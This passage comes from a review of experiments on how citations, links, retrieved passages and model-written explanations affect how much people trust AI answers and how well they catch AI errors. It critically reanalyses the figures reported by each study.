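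Votes on real chatbot answers suggest that people prefer answers with more citations. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 votes from people who asked a question and chose between answers from two anonymous search models. If two answers were otherwise equal, the one with a typical advantage in the number of citations (one standard deviation) would win roughly 55% of the time.

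Miroyan and colleagues then had a language model judge whether the citations in about 800 conversations supported the claims beside them. Supporting and irrelevant citations were almost equally associated with winning users' votes, with coefficients of 0.285 and 0.273. This fits the idea that people respond to the presence of citations, whether or not those citations support the claims. But this is only a correlation, and a model that searches more widely may both cite more and write better answers. People may also vote for an answer because it is more useful, without trusting it more.

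With the number of citations held constant, voters favoured answers that cited programming sites, community blogs and social media, and disfavoured those that cited Wikipedia, so the look of authority can't fully explain their preferences either. Miroyan and colleagues looked at the rejected answers and suspect that Wikipedia articles were often too broad for the question or too out of date.

Researchers seem to dislike heavy citation when they judge answers in their own field. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analysed 12,249 choices that 102 researchers made between pairs of answers to scientific questions. A one-standard-deviation advantage in the number of citations made an answer 3.5 percentage points less likely to be chosen, while the same advantage in the variety of sources made it 1.8 points more likely.

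This conflicts with the Search Arena result less than it seems to. Miroyan and colleagues counted cited sources, whereas Hou and colleagues counted every citation in the text and measured variety separately. A paragraph that cites the same paper six times would score high on Hou and colleagues' citation count but low on variety. Both groups of voters may like to see several sources, and researchers may find repeated citations tiresome.

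Hou and colleagues found the same two preferences in a smaller set of 169 comparisons by annotators with PhD-level training. These annotators also penalised answers whose citation numbers didn't match the reference list, a flaw readers can spot without opening the sources.

Companies use choices like these to train models, and often have another language model make them to save money. The four models that Hou and colleagues tested as judges favored varied citations more strongly than the researchers did, although the models could not open the sources. A one-standard-deviation advantage in variety raised an answer's chance of winning by 5.2 to 7.5 percentage points across the models, compared with 1.8 points among the researchers. Training on such judgements could teach a chatbot to cite in a way that looks good, whether or not the sources support its claims.

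### Whether random citations raise trust

Ding and colleagues report in their abstract that the increase in trust "held true even when the citations were random", but their full results support this less directly than one would expect.

The main regression adjusts for age, education and other characteristics. It has one term for the presence of any citation (+0.394) and another for random citations (−0.268). On the usual reading, a valid citation raises trust by 0.394 compared with none, and a random one raises it by 0.394 − 0.268 = 0.126. Both terms are statistically significant, but the first compares valid citations with none, and the second compares random citations with valid ones. Ding and colleagues did not test whether the 0.126 difference between random citations and none is distinguishable from zero.

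The one direct comparison between random citations and no citations counts answers with random citations only if participants checked the citations by hovering over them. Those answers had an average rating of 7.55, slightly below the 7.73 for answers without citations, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.38). The comparison is weak evidence of how unread citations affect trust, because it leaves out every answer whose citations went unread.

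The published figures also don't fit together well. If the regression terms mean what they appear to mean, cited answers as a whole should score about 0.28 above uncited ones, but the raw averages differ by 0.41. Based on the raw averages, answers with random citations score about 0.26 above those with none. The demographic adjustments may explain part of the mismatch. The "random" label may also have covered some people in the group without citations, for whom it meant nothing.

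The regression also treats each participant's ten ratings as if they came from ten different people, which makes the results look more certain than they are. Li and Aral had nine ratings per person, and when they used a method that accounts for this, the uncertainty around their main effect of references roughly doubled. If the same correction applied to Ding and colleagues' data, the effect of having a citation would remain significant, though only just, but the difference between random and valid citations would not.

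Checking the links probably doesn't explain the 0.268-point gap in average ratings between answers with valid links and answers with random ones. The citations look the same until someone checks them, and participants did so in only 193 of 1,976 cited answers (9.8%). If they checked both kinds equally often, ratings of the checked answers would have to differ by about 2.7 points to produce that gap. Checked answers with random links averaged 7.55, so those with valid links would have to average more than 10, the top of the scale. Participants who checked a random citation also didn't become less trusting on later questions. The gap seems more likely to come from chance differences between the 87 people who got random links and the 110 who got valid ones.

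This makes the abstract's claim more plausible. In nine out of ten cited answers, participants saw only a numeral, so any boost from the numeral must have been the same for random and valid links. The evidence for the claim is the low rate of checking and the overall effect of citations, not a test of random citations.

Ding and colleagues also report that trust was lower when participants checked. They take this as support for Baier's view that doubt leads people to monitor. But the data are correlational, and some people may have checked first and then lowered their rating because of what they found. Hovering is also a rough measure of checking. In the group with five citations, 59 of 101 people hovered at least once, compared with 24 of 96 in the group with one. More sources may make people more curious, but a cursor is also more likely to cross one of five citations by accident.

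### The same answers with and without references

Ding and colleagues let people ask their own questions, so their groups saw different answers. Li and Aral avoided this by showing everyone the same nine answers, collected from Google's AI Overviews in January 2024. Five were about policy disputes, such as whether more gun control would increase or reduce crime. The other four covered inflation, jobs replaced by AI, adult vaccines and climate change.

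About 800 people saw the plain text and knew AI had written it. Other groups of similar size each saw the same text with one change. For one group, Li and Aral presented the text as a traditional Google result and said AI had not created it. The table gives the average effect of each change on seven-point scales.

| Change to the plain AI answer | Trust | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| Adding clickable references | +0.09 | +0.12 |
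| Presenting the text as traditional search | +0.04 | +0.14 |
| Explaining how AI search works | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| Highlighting uncertain statements | −0.16 | −0.18 |
| Showing how many users found it helpful | +0.02 | +0.02 |

References have a real but very small effect, less than a tenth of the typical variation in ratings. The effect passes the stricter test above, in which Li and Aral repeatedly reshuffled people between the groups to see how often chance alone would produce such a difference (p = 0.03 for trust and 0.04 for sharing).

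People trusted AI search less than traditional search, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.27). They were, however, more willing to share text that they believed came from traditional search (p = 0.02). References raised trust at least as much as the traditional label did, which was enough to offset any suspicion of AI.

The helpfulness figures had almost no effect on average because high and low numbers moved trust in opposite directions. Li and Aral told participants that some percentage of users had found the information helpful, but drew the number at random from either a high range (65% to 95%) or a low one (5% to 35%). Trust was 0.21 lower with low numbers than with high ones. If people saw the two versions about equally often, high numbers raised trust by about 0.12 compared with no feedback, roughly as much as references did, and low numbers reduced it by about 0.09.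 The figures are a purer test of social proof than citations are, because they describe what other people supposedly thought.

Highlighting had the largest effects. Participants learned that green meant Google had found similar content elsewhere, and that orange meant it had found conflicting content or nothing relevant. Answers with only orange highlighting scored 0.34 lower on trust than answers with both colours, and 0.49 lower on willingness to share. Li and Aral conclude that highlighting reduces trust whether the system's confidence is high or low. But if the two versions appeared about equally often, their averages suggest that orange alone cut trust by roughly 0.33 and that both colours together left it almost unchanged. No group saw only green, so the experiment cannot show how green alone would affect trust.

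### Broken and irrelevant links

Li and Aral also varied the quality of the references. For seven of the nine answers, they prepared a second version with one bad link, and each participant saw some answers with the bad link and some without. Trust was 0.02 lower with the bad link, which is not significant, and any true drop was probably smaller than about 0.05. Willingness to share was also unchanged.

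People seem not to have noticed the bad links. Those with references spent about six seconds longer and made 0.33 more clicks per answer than those without, so the extra clicks opened at most about one source for every three answers. They put the most effort into the first answers they saw. But people whose first answer contained a bad link trusted it no less, and the bad links had no significant effect on time or clicks.

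Taken at face value, the two experiments disagree, since Ding and colleagues found lower trust in random citations. Several differences in design could explain this:

- Ding and colleagues replaced every link, while Li and Aral replaced one and left the others intact.
- A hover was enough to reveal an absurd web address in Ding and colleagues' study. Li and Aral's participants had to click.
- In five of Li and Aral's seven answers, the bad link was broken, and people may blame a dead link on the website. Only two answers had a working link to an irrelevant page, so the result for irrelevant pages is much less precise.
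- People may look harder at answers to questions they chose themselves.

These are good reasons to expect a difference, but only if people looked at the links, and too few of Ding and colleagues' participants did so to produce the reported gap. Li and Aral's comparison is more trustworthy because the same people rated answers with good and bad links. It shows that one bad link among several usually goes unnoticed, but not that people who opened the links would accept an answer whose links were all irrelevant.

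### Topics and groups of people

References significantly raised trust for three of Li and Aral's nine topics: jobs replaced by AI, civilian oversight of the police and government policy on inflation. They had no significant effect for gun control, immigration, taxes, healthcare, vaccines or climate change. Perhaps people already have firm views on most of those six topics that references don't change, although Li and Aral didn't measure prior views. Trust was highest for climate change and lowest for gun control, regardless of the design.

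Highlighting lowered trust on a different set of topics (inflation, taxes, healthcare, vaccines and climate change), so the topics on which people respond more strongly depend on the signal.

In Ding and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, trust ratings were 0.31 points higher for political questions than for other questions. Ding and colleagues suggest that people phrase political questions to fit their own views and then get agreeable answers. That would explain why politics raised trust in their experiment while gun control, a question Li and Aral assigned to everyone, ranked last in theirs. But neither study recorded whether the answers matched what people already believed. Ding and colleagues also found ratings 0.37 points higher for factual questions than for others, possibly because people could compare the answers with what they knew.

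In Li and Aral's sample, people with a college degree, people with experience in technology jobs and Republicans trusted AI answers more than others did. References raised trust more among people without a degree, people outside the technology industry and Democrats. This may be because references reassure people who are otherwise doubtful and add little for people who are already comfortable with AI.

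Experience with AI fits this pattern less well. Frequent users trusted AI answers more, but the effect of references did not differ significantly with how often people used AI. Li and Aral's conclusion still lists inexperienced users among those most swayed by references, which goes beyond their results. The written explanation of how AI search works fits the pattern better, since it raised trust among people who had never used generative AI but had no effect on average.

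### When the evidence is already on the screen

Most citations send the reader to another document. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a chatbot that analyses records of website visits and cites the steps it used to calculate each figure. If it reports that 31.3% of mobile shoppers in South Africa abandoned their carts, a panel shows that 67.3% added an item and 36% reached the checkout. Users can normally see these steps by hovering.

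In the experiments, Law and colleagues left the panel open beside each claim. Ninety people whose jobs involved data analysis rated ten correct statements from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). Thirty saw only the statements, thirty also saw citations, and thirty also saw the code behind the statements and its output.

| | Statements only | Code | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived accuracy | 0.93 | 2.44 | 2.55 |
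| Self-rated understanding of the steps | 1.00 | 1.47 | 2.40 |

Citations raised both perceived accuracy and people's sense of understanding. Code raised perceived accuracy almost as much, even though 17 of the 30 people who saw it were beginners at programming or had never programmed, but it did not significantly improve the group's sense of understanding. It seems that people trusted the code because it looked rigorous. A more charitable explanation is that they could find the same number in the output and reasonably take it as confirmation without following the code.

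A second experiment with 90 new people included four wrong statements among the ten. In one, the chatbot had reported a ratio of 1,844 as "over 2,000". In another, it had given a figure for all age groups as if it applied only to people aged 45 to 70. People who saw only the statements could not tell which were wrong, and rated the wrong ones higher (1.63) than the right ones (1.11). People who also saw code rated the wrong ones 0.03. Those who saw citations rated the wrong ones −2.17 and the right ones 2.79.

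Explicit warnings helped produce this impressive separation. Law and colleagues highlighted every wrong claim in red, along with the conflicting figure in the panel, to imitate a system that had checked the answer and caught the mistakes. No group saw wrong statements with ordinary citations, so the result shows that people believe a clear and accurate warning. The experiment didn't test how people would respond if a chatbot missed its own mistake and highlighted it in the same blue as a correct claim.

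How well participants understood is also uncertain, because they rated their own understanding. In the second experiment, participants who saw code and those who saw citations gave similar ratings (1.90 and 1.77), both higher than the group that saw neither (0.97). Some people who saw citations said they could follow the steps but couldn't see why the system then got the answer wrong.

### From higher trust to over-reliance

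To show that citations cause over-reliance, a study would need to include wrong answers, record what people did with them, and have a comparison group without citations. Evidence that even irrelevant citations raise trust would not be enough.

Ding and colleagues have the comparison group but neither of the others. They didn't check whether GPT-4's answers were right, and if most of them were, people who gave higher ratings may have been closer to the truth. Trusting a right answer because of irrelevant citations is poor reasoning, but it isn't over-reliance.

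Li and Aral's study provides some evidence, almost by accident, that references can raise trust in a wrong answer. Google's answer about fighting inflation recommended raising government spending and cutting taxes, which are measures against deflation, and cited an article on how governments fight deflation. Inflation was one of the three topics for which references significantly raised both trust and willingness to share, so the references made people more willing to share an answer with a serious error. This is more worrying than anything in the comparison of good and bad links, but it is only one answer, and participants only stated an intention to share it.

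A rise in average trust also has no fixed effect on behaviour. Suppose someone acts on an answer whenever their trust reaches 7 out of 10. A citation that raises their trust from 6.8 to 7.2 changes their decision, but the same increase from 7.7 to 8.1 does not. The number of people just below their threshold depends on the stakes and on how easily they could look elsewhere, and neither experiment measured it. The small effect in Li and Aral's study could therefore mean a few extra mistakes or almost none. Recording people's final answers, as Kim and colleagues did, is a better way to measure the effect on mistakes.

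Trust in a system can fall while people's judgement improves. In Law and colleagues' second experiment, people who saw citations with errors in red were by far the best at telling right statements from wrong ones. They rated the chatbot less reliable overall (0.77) than people who saw code did (1.80), because they had noticed its mistakes. Law and colleagues point out that they measured perceptions, not decisions, and that someone who recognises a wrong figure may still not know how to correct it.

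## Model-written explanations compared with retrieved passages and links

Citations raise trust slightly before anyone reads them, but this increase doesn't show whether they lead people to right answers or wrong ones more often. Several experiments have tested this by recording how people respond to right and wrong answers with different kinds of support. Most compare links or retrieved passages with model-written explanations.

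Model-written explanations usually make people accept more answers, including some wrong ones, while links and retrieved passages make them better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. But the size of the effect varies widely between experiments, and which format is better depends on how often the system is wrong.

### Links and explanations beside Theta's answers

Kim and colleagues gave each of their 308 participants eight questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Theta, the fictional model, answered four correctly and four incorrectly. Half of its responses included a one-paragraph explanation, and half included three clickable links. Every participant saw each of the eight combinations of correctness, explanation and links once. The table shows how often participants agreed with Theta.

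| Theta's response | Agreement when right | Agreement when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Because Kim and colleagues chose misleading questions, the useful comparisons are within each column. Links alone raised agreement with right answers by 6.2 points and cut agreement with wrong answers by 10 points. Explanations alone raised agreement with right answers by 11 points, but also raised agreement with wrong answers by 4.6 points.

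The 4.6-point rise is uncertain, with a margin of error of about 6 points if the responses are treated as independent. The evidence is stronger for responses that already had links, where adding an explanation raised agreement with wrong answers by 8.7 points, with a margin of about 7. This increase undid most of the benefit of the links.

Participants also rated how well each response justified its answer, on a seven-point scale. Explanations without links scored almost the same whether Theta was right (5.52) or wrong (5.51). Links without explanations scored 4.45 when Theta was right and 3.90 when it was wrong. Explanations also made participants less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. When Theta was wrong, 65.3% wanted to ask one if it gave only the answer, 47.1% if it added links, and 27.6% if it added an explanation.

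The links in this experiment were unusually helpful. Kim and colleagues took them from Perplexity, found that the pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate, and then attached them to answers they had deliberately made wrong. Anyone who opened a link therefore had a good chance of discovering the error, and 45 participants wrote that they had overruled Theta because the links contradicted it. The same situation arises when a system finds a good page and misreads it, as Google's did with Yo-Yo Ma. The experiment provides little evidence about systems that copy a mistake from their source, because the link would then seem to confirm the error.

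Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link, while 45 opened at least one every time they could. When Theta was wrong and showed links, participants who opened one still answered correctly only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who opened none. The links may not account for the whole gap, because careful people may click more.

### Explanations that contradict themselves

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. In one, Theta wrote that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. In another, it wrote that skin contains a higher percentage of water than lungs do, but gave figures of 64% for skin and 83% for lungs.

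In Kim and colleagues' study, participants agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanations were inconsistent, compared with 83.3% when they were consistent. The contradictions arose naturally and on only three questions, so part of the gap may come from the questions themselves. But 19 participants wrote that they had disagreed with Theta because it contradicted itself, so at least some people read the explanations closely enough to notice.

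People still accepted seven in ten of these answers, which is discouraging because each contradiction was within a single short paragraph and could be spotted without outside knowledge. Readers would probably catch fewer contradictions in a long technical report, where the conflicting statements may be pages apart.

### Three ways to check extracted data

In the CSIRO experiment, Irons and colleagues had an AI fill in five fields, such as the study's location and main finding, for each of three articles. Three groups of 54 people then checked the 15 answers, of which 30% on average were wrong.

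- One group had the full article as a PDF, which they could search.
- Another had the three paragraphs that best matched the answer and the name of its field, according to the ranking formula BM25.
- The third had a model-written explanation and no access to the article.

| | Full article | Three passages | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
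| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Confidence in own judgement (1–5) | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Trust in the AI's answers (1–7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, and confidence was almost identical. Participants found the task less demanding with passages or explanations than with the full article. A company that measured only speed, average accuracy and workload would choose the explanations.

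The acceptance rates reveal the problem. Accuracy and acceptance both count the right answers that people accept. They differ only in how they treat wrong answers, since acceptance counts the wrong answers that people accept and accuracy counts those they reject. If *w* is the share of answers that are wrong, and *f* is the share of those wrong answers that people accept, then

acceptance − accuracy = *w* × *f* − *w* × (1 − *f*)

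which rearranges to

*f* = 1/2 + (acceptance − accuracy) ÷ (2 × *w*)

For the explanation group, this gives 0.5 + (0.865 − 0.808) ÷ 0.6, or about 60%. The same figures give the share of correct answers that each group rejected.

| | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Full article | 26% | 9% |
| Three passages | 19% | 16% |
| Explanation | 60% | 2% |

People with explanations missed about three times as many errors as people with passages. Average accuracy did not show this difference because the explanation group also accepted nearly every right answer. These estimates assume that 30% of the answers in each group were wrong, but they would change by only about two points if the true share were 28% or 32%. Irons and colleagues also tested accuracy on the wrong answers directly and found consistent results, with the explanation group scoring 1.18 standard deviations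 below the full-article group and 1.78 below the passage group.

The speed advantage of explanations may be smaller than it looks, because the times cover only correct judgements. By the same arithmetic, users accepted a right answer in about 85% of the explanation group's correct judgements, compared with 71% for passages and 74% for the full article. If accepting an answer takes less time than finding a reason to reject it, this difference would account for some of the explanation group's speed.

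#### What the explaining model had to do

Irons and colleagues prompted the model to "justify why this answer is appropriate", even when the answer was wrong. The model sometimes explained why the answer was incorrect instead, and the researchers kept those explanations. Participants, however, had read that a different AI would check the answer and explain why it thought the answer was correct or not. They therefore expected an independent check but often got an argument for the answer.

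The 60% figure therefore probably overstates the harm from a model that actually checks for mistakes. It is more relevant to chatbots that explain their own answers, since these also tend to produce text that fits the answer they have already given. Because some of the explanations revealed the error, people may have accepted more than 60% of the wrong answers that the explanations defended.

Participants didn't rate the explanations as more trustworthy than the other kinds of support, giving them 5.7, compared with 5.7 for the full article and 5.5 for passages. But those who saw explanations reported higher trust in the AI that had filled in the table, even though it was the same AI for everyone. Asking users only whether they trusted the explanations would have missed this difference.

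#### Simple and synthesized answers

Irons and colleagues also compared simple answers (the location and the technology used) with synthesized ones, which were lists or summaries of threats, findings and recommended actions. Accuracy on simple answers did not differ significantly between the groups. On synthesized answers, people with the full article were more accurate than people with explanations, and people with explanations accepted far more answers than either other group. This analysis was exploratory, so it needs repeating.

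One of the articles shows why synthesized answers are harder to check. It recommended feeding predators across estates in the Cairngorms to keep them from raiding the nests of the capercaillie, a large grouse. The false version of this recommendation kept the feeding and the location but added restrictions on hunting permits and a public education campaign. To reject it, a reader has to confirm that the article never recommends those additions, which is possible by searching the full article but not by reading only three paragraphs of it.

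This may explain why the passage group accepted fewer synthesized answers than the full-article group. Irons and colleagues suggest that people preferred to reject answers they couldn't fully confirm. This caution also led them to reject many right answers.

### When the model chooses its own verdict

In the Theta and CSIRO experiments, researchers deliberately asked a model to argue for wrong answers. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had already found the same problem with mistakes a model made without being asked to. They used 200 claims from a collection that people had written to fool others. For each claim, they gave GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, ten paragraphs from Wikipedia and asked whether the claim was true and why. It judged 78% of the claims correctly.

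Eighty crowd workers, split into five groups of 16, then judged 20 claims each. One group had no help. The table separates the claims by whether GPT-3.5's single explanation gave the right verdict.

| Shown with the claim | Accuracy when the explanation was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Ten retrieved passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
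| Explanation and passages | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |

Across all claims, people were right 74% of the time with explanations, 73% with passages, and 59% with no help. Reading an explanation took about one minute per claim, while reading the passages took two and a half. But when the explanation was wrong, people who read it did worse than people with no help.

Many participants said the explanations looked convincing, especially those that quoted the retrieved passages, even if the quotation or the reasoning was wrong. Retrieval can therefore make a bad explanation more persuasive by adding authentic detail. Other participants said they knew nothing about the topic and simply trusted ChatGPT.

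When participants recognized that an explanation was wrong, the most common reason they gave was that it contradicted itself (40.7% of reasons). One true claim was that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT labeled the claim false, but its explanation placed his death in Osterville, Massachusetts, and his burial in the Bronx. As with Theta's contradictions, readers could find the mistake from the explanation alone.

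#### Adding passages to an explanation

People shown both the explanation and the retrieved passages can check one against the other. In Si and colleagues' experiment, people with both caught somewhat more errors (43%) than people with only the explanation (35%), but fewer than people with only the passages (54%). They probably did read the passages, since they took 2.7 minutes per claim, about as long as people with passages alone.

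Neither difference was statistically significant, and groups of 16 are too small to rule out a useful benefit. But the same pattern appeared in the Theta experiment, which had many more participants. When Theta was wrong, participants answered correctly 31.8% of the time with links alone and 23.1% when they also had an explanation, so evidence seems to help less when it comes with a confident explanation.

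In 18.5% of cases, the ten retrieved paragraphs did not contain everything needed to judge the claim. GPT-3.5 was right less often in those cases (67.6% against 80.4%), and so were the people who relied on the passages. When retrieval fails, both the explanation and the evidence for checking it get worse.

#### Arguments on both sides

Si and colleagues also had ChatGPT write one argument that the claim was true and another that it was false. Showing both, which they call a contrastive explanation, raised people's accuracy from 35% to 56% on claims where the single explanation was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% on claims where the single explanation was right. The single explanation was right far more often than it was wrong, so people would have done better on average with it alone.

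Participants mostly chose whichever argument seemed stronger, which is unreliable when a model can invent facts for either side. For example, for the false claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins, the supporting argument repeated that ranking and the opposing argument correctly ranked him fifth, but participants had nothing on the screen that could show them which was right.

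ChatGPT sometimes failed to argue for the wrong side, which revealed the correct answer. Participants mentioned that both arguments led to the same answer in 26.9% of the explanations they gave for their choices. Newer models can probably make a better case for a false claim, so this clue may have become less common.

### Evidence on the same screen

Explanations do not always measurably increase over-reliance. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 crowd workers reviewed eight verdicts from Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized open model, on claims from fact-checking websites. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Without leaving the screen, all participants could open the two documents the model had used. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

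One group saw only the verdict and a certainty score, and used 35.5% of the wrong verdicts. A second group also saw an explanation for the verdict and used 39.5%. A third saw an explanation of what made the model more or less certain and used 32.1%. These differences were not statistically significant.

Easy access to the evidence may be the reason. All but three of the 208 participants opened at least one document, whereas most of Kim and colleagues' participants never opened a link. Explanations did reduce reading. Participants with explanations opened all the evidence 55% to 57% of the time, compared with 83% for those without. Some participants wrote that they used the explanations as summaries and spotted errors in the model's logic by comparing the explanations with the documents.

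The result conflicts with the Theta experiment less than it appears to. Explanations for the verdict raised the use of wrong verdicts by 4 points, close to the 4.6-point rise in agreement with Theta's wrong answers. With about 276 judgements of wrong verdicts in each group, the margin of error is roughly 8 points, so Warren and colleagues cannot rule out a moderate effect or no effect at all.

Warren and colleagues' design also encouraged caution. Participants could choose "do more research" without having to do any, whereas someone who chose it at work would have to spend time on the research. In early trials with a simple true-or-false question, people read the documents and largely ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the task and added a five-minute limit to make participants consider its output. People still read a lot of the evidence after that change, which is encouraging, but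 assessing claims was their only task in the study.

### How accurate a system must be before explanations pay

People with explanations do better when the system is right, and people with evidence do better when it is wrong. There must therefore be some level of system accuracy above which explanations produce more right answers overall. If the system is right in a share *p* of cases, Si and colleagues' figures give an expected accuracy of

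- 87% × *p* + 35% × (1 − *p*) with explanations
- 79% × *p* + 54% × (1 − *p*) with passages.

The two are equal when *p* is about 70%. The same calculation gives about 75% for Theta's explanations against its links, and about 74% for explanations against passages in the CSIRO experiment. Each result has a wide margin of error, so their closeness is partly luck. All three also depend on the assumption that people would behave the same way if errors were rarer.

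Many systems are now well above this level on everyday questions. For example, Google's AI Overviews were correct 91% of the time in Oumi's test. A model-written explanation may therefore be the better choice for someone who wants the most correct answers in the least time.

But people often care more about one kind of mistake than the other. Suppose an AI fills in 1,000 table cells and gets 100 wrong. If people behaved as they did in the CSIRO experiment, the results would be roughly as follows.

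| Support | Errors left in the table | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Full article | 26 | 82 |
| Three passages | 19 | 143 |
| Explanation | 60 | 17 |

Explanations lead to the fewest total mistakes (77, compared with 108 and 162), but the most errors in the finished table. Someone will probably recheck a rejected answer, but nobody has a reason to return to an accepted one. Rechecking 126 more right answers to remove about 40 more errors would be worthwhile in a review of drug trials, but probably not in a list of restaurant opening hours.

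### Whether the content matters

People might accept an answer because its explanation persuades them, or merely because it has one. Psychologists distinguish these two possibilities with placebo explanations, which sound like reasons but contain no useful information, such as "we recommend this meal because our system selected it for you".

*Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) summarizes earlier experiments with people on placebo explanations, which had mixed results. In one, placebo explanations changed trust in a system for recommending healthy choices as much as real explanations did. In another, they strongly increased agreement with an AI classifier. But in two others, they improved people's impressions only when the explanation or decision seemed to come from a human rather than a machine.

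#### A placebo test with models as judges

In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) ran a placebo test of explanations written by current language models, but the judges were also language models (GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1). A forecasting program predicted a household's weekly electricity use, and the judges estimated how far off each prediction was. They received either no explanation, an explanation of that prediction, or one for a different week's prediction.

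| Explanation shown | Accuracy | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| For this prediction | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| For a different week | 45.8% | 3.90 |

Lukassen and colleagues go too far, even for these two models, when they conclude that the presence of text raised confidence and its content did not. The increases are tiny, and the effect of the mismatched text narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051). Failing to find a difference between real and mismatched explanations also doesn't show that they work equally well.

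A further test suggests that the content of an explanation can mislead people. Lukassen and colleagues fed the forecasting program false figures for past electricity use, which made its predictions unreliable. The judges recognised this 30% of the time without an explanation and 15% of the time with one. The explanations accurately described how the program had used the false figures, and this apparently made bad predictions look reasonable.

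Lukassen and colleagues say that they have not tested people. They expect people to be more easily swayed by fluent text, which is plausible, but their data cannot show it.

#### A false-trust test with people as judges

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) used human judges, in five groups of 25. Participants had finished high school and judged an AI's answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, which they could usually follow but not solve. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgment, so they had some reason to be careful.

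| Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Explanation for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

A reasoning trace is the steps a model writes out before it answers. Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, but their figures support this only weakly. One-sided explanations raised acceptance of wrong answers by 3.8 points and of right answers by 13.6. Traces raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, as useful information would.

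The name of their main measure, false trust, adds to the confusion. They define it as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. False trust was highest in the group with no explanation (47.3%), and every kind of explanation reduced it, to between 40.9% and 43.9%. False trust also differs from over-reliance, which other studies measure as the share of wrong answers that people accept.

The group shown arguments for and against had the lowest false trust and accepted wrong answers least often. But each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so differences of less than about 14 points, including the 7-point benefit of showing both sides, could be due to chance.

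Participants found one-sided explanations most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer. They said these explanations helped in 83% of cases, compared with 56.5% for reasoning traces, even though a different model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote them after DeepSeek-R1 had answered the problems. Similarly, nine of the 16 people whom Kim and colleagues interviewed took ChatGPT's explanations as an at least partly faithful account of how it had reached its answers.

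Together, these experiments suggest that an explanation's content matters when readers are able to judge it, and that a contradiction or an opposing argument gives them something to judge. Readers who know too little to find a flaw can't tell a good explanation from a bad one. For example, participants rated Theta's explanations almost the same whether its answers were right or wrong.

### Help with finding and help with deciding

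Irons and colleagues explain their results with an idea from research on automation. Machines that gather information usually improve people's performance, but those that recommend decisions add the risk that people will pay less attention, learn less about the situation and become worse at noticing when the machine has failed.

Retrieved passages help readers find evidence, but readers still have to compare it with the claim they are checking. Suppose a table says that researchers tracked an animal with thermal-imaging drones, and a retrieved passage says they used motion-activated cameras. The reader has to compare the two to notice the conflict. A model-written explanation that argues for the drones recommends accepting the table's claim. It may never mention the cameras, and the reader can agree with it without comparing anything.

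Two-sided arguments provide some of the best evidence for this idea, because they are written by a model but don't recommend a single answer. When Si and colleagues' participants read both sides, their accuracy on claims that the single explanation got wrong rose to 56%, about the same as with passages. This suggests that fluent writing isn't the whole problem, since two-sided arguments would then mislead people as much as ordinary explanations do. Participants' lower accuracy on the other claims also fits, because people sometimes make mistakes when they have to decide for themselves.

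However, none of these experiments isolates the effect of a recommendation. Si and colleagues' explanation group saw a verdict and reasons, while their passage group saw neither. In the CSIRO experiment, everyone saw the AI's answer, but the explanation group also appeared to get a second AI's opinion. Three other experiments kept the recommendation the same and varied the reasons. In these, explanations for the answer raised acceptance of wrong answers by only 4.6 points with Theta (when it showed no links), 4 points in Warren and colleagues' experiment and 3.8 points in Palod and colleagues'. In the CSIRO experiment, acceptance of wrong answers was about 33 points higher with explanations than with the full article.

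People may be persuaded less by reasons than by what looks like independent agreement, but the experiments also differed in their tasks and in the support available to the comparison groups. Researchers could test this explanation by telling one group that a second AI considers the answer correct, without giving reasons. If that group accepted as many errors as the group that saw explanations, the second AI's judgment would account for the effect.

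*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) proposes judging explanations by whether they help people tell correct answers from incorrect ones. It finds that making explanations better at this requires outside information suited to the subject. On this view, an explanation can help readers find the evidence if it points them to the sentence that settles the question, which is not possible when its reasons come only from the model's own answer.

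Passages are not always neutral either. A system that shows only the paragraphs that support its answer is recommending a decision, even if it never states one. The search in the CSIRO experiment was slightly biased in this way, since it looked for paragraphs that shared words with the AI's answer, even when the answer was wrong. People still caught about four in five errors, probably because a short, accurate article contains little that supports a false answer. A search of the whole web may find much more text that supports one.

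## How often users open sources and what checking changes

Users can catch a mistake through a link only if they open it, and most of Kim and colleagues' participants never opened one. Skipping the links may be reasonable, since many answers are right and reading a source takes time.

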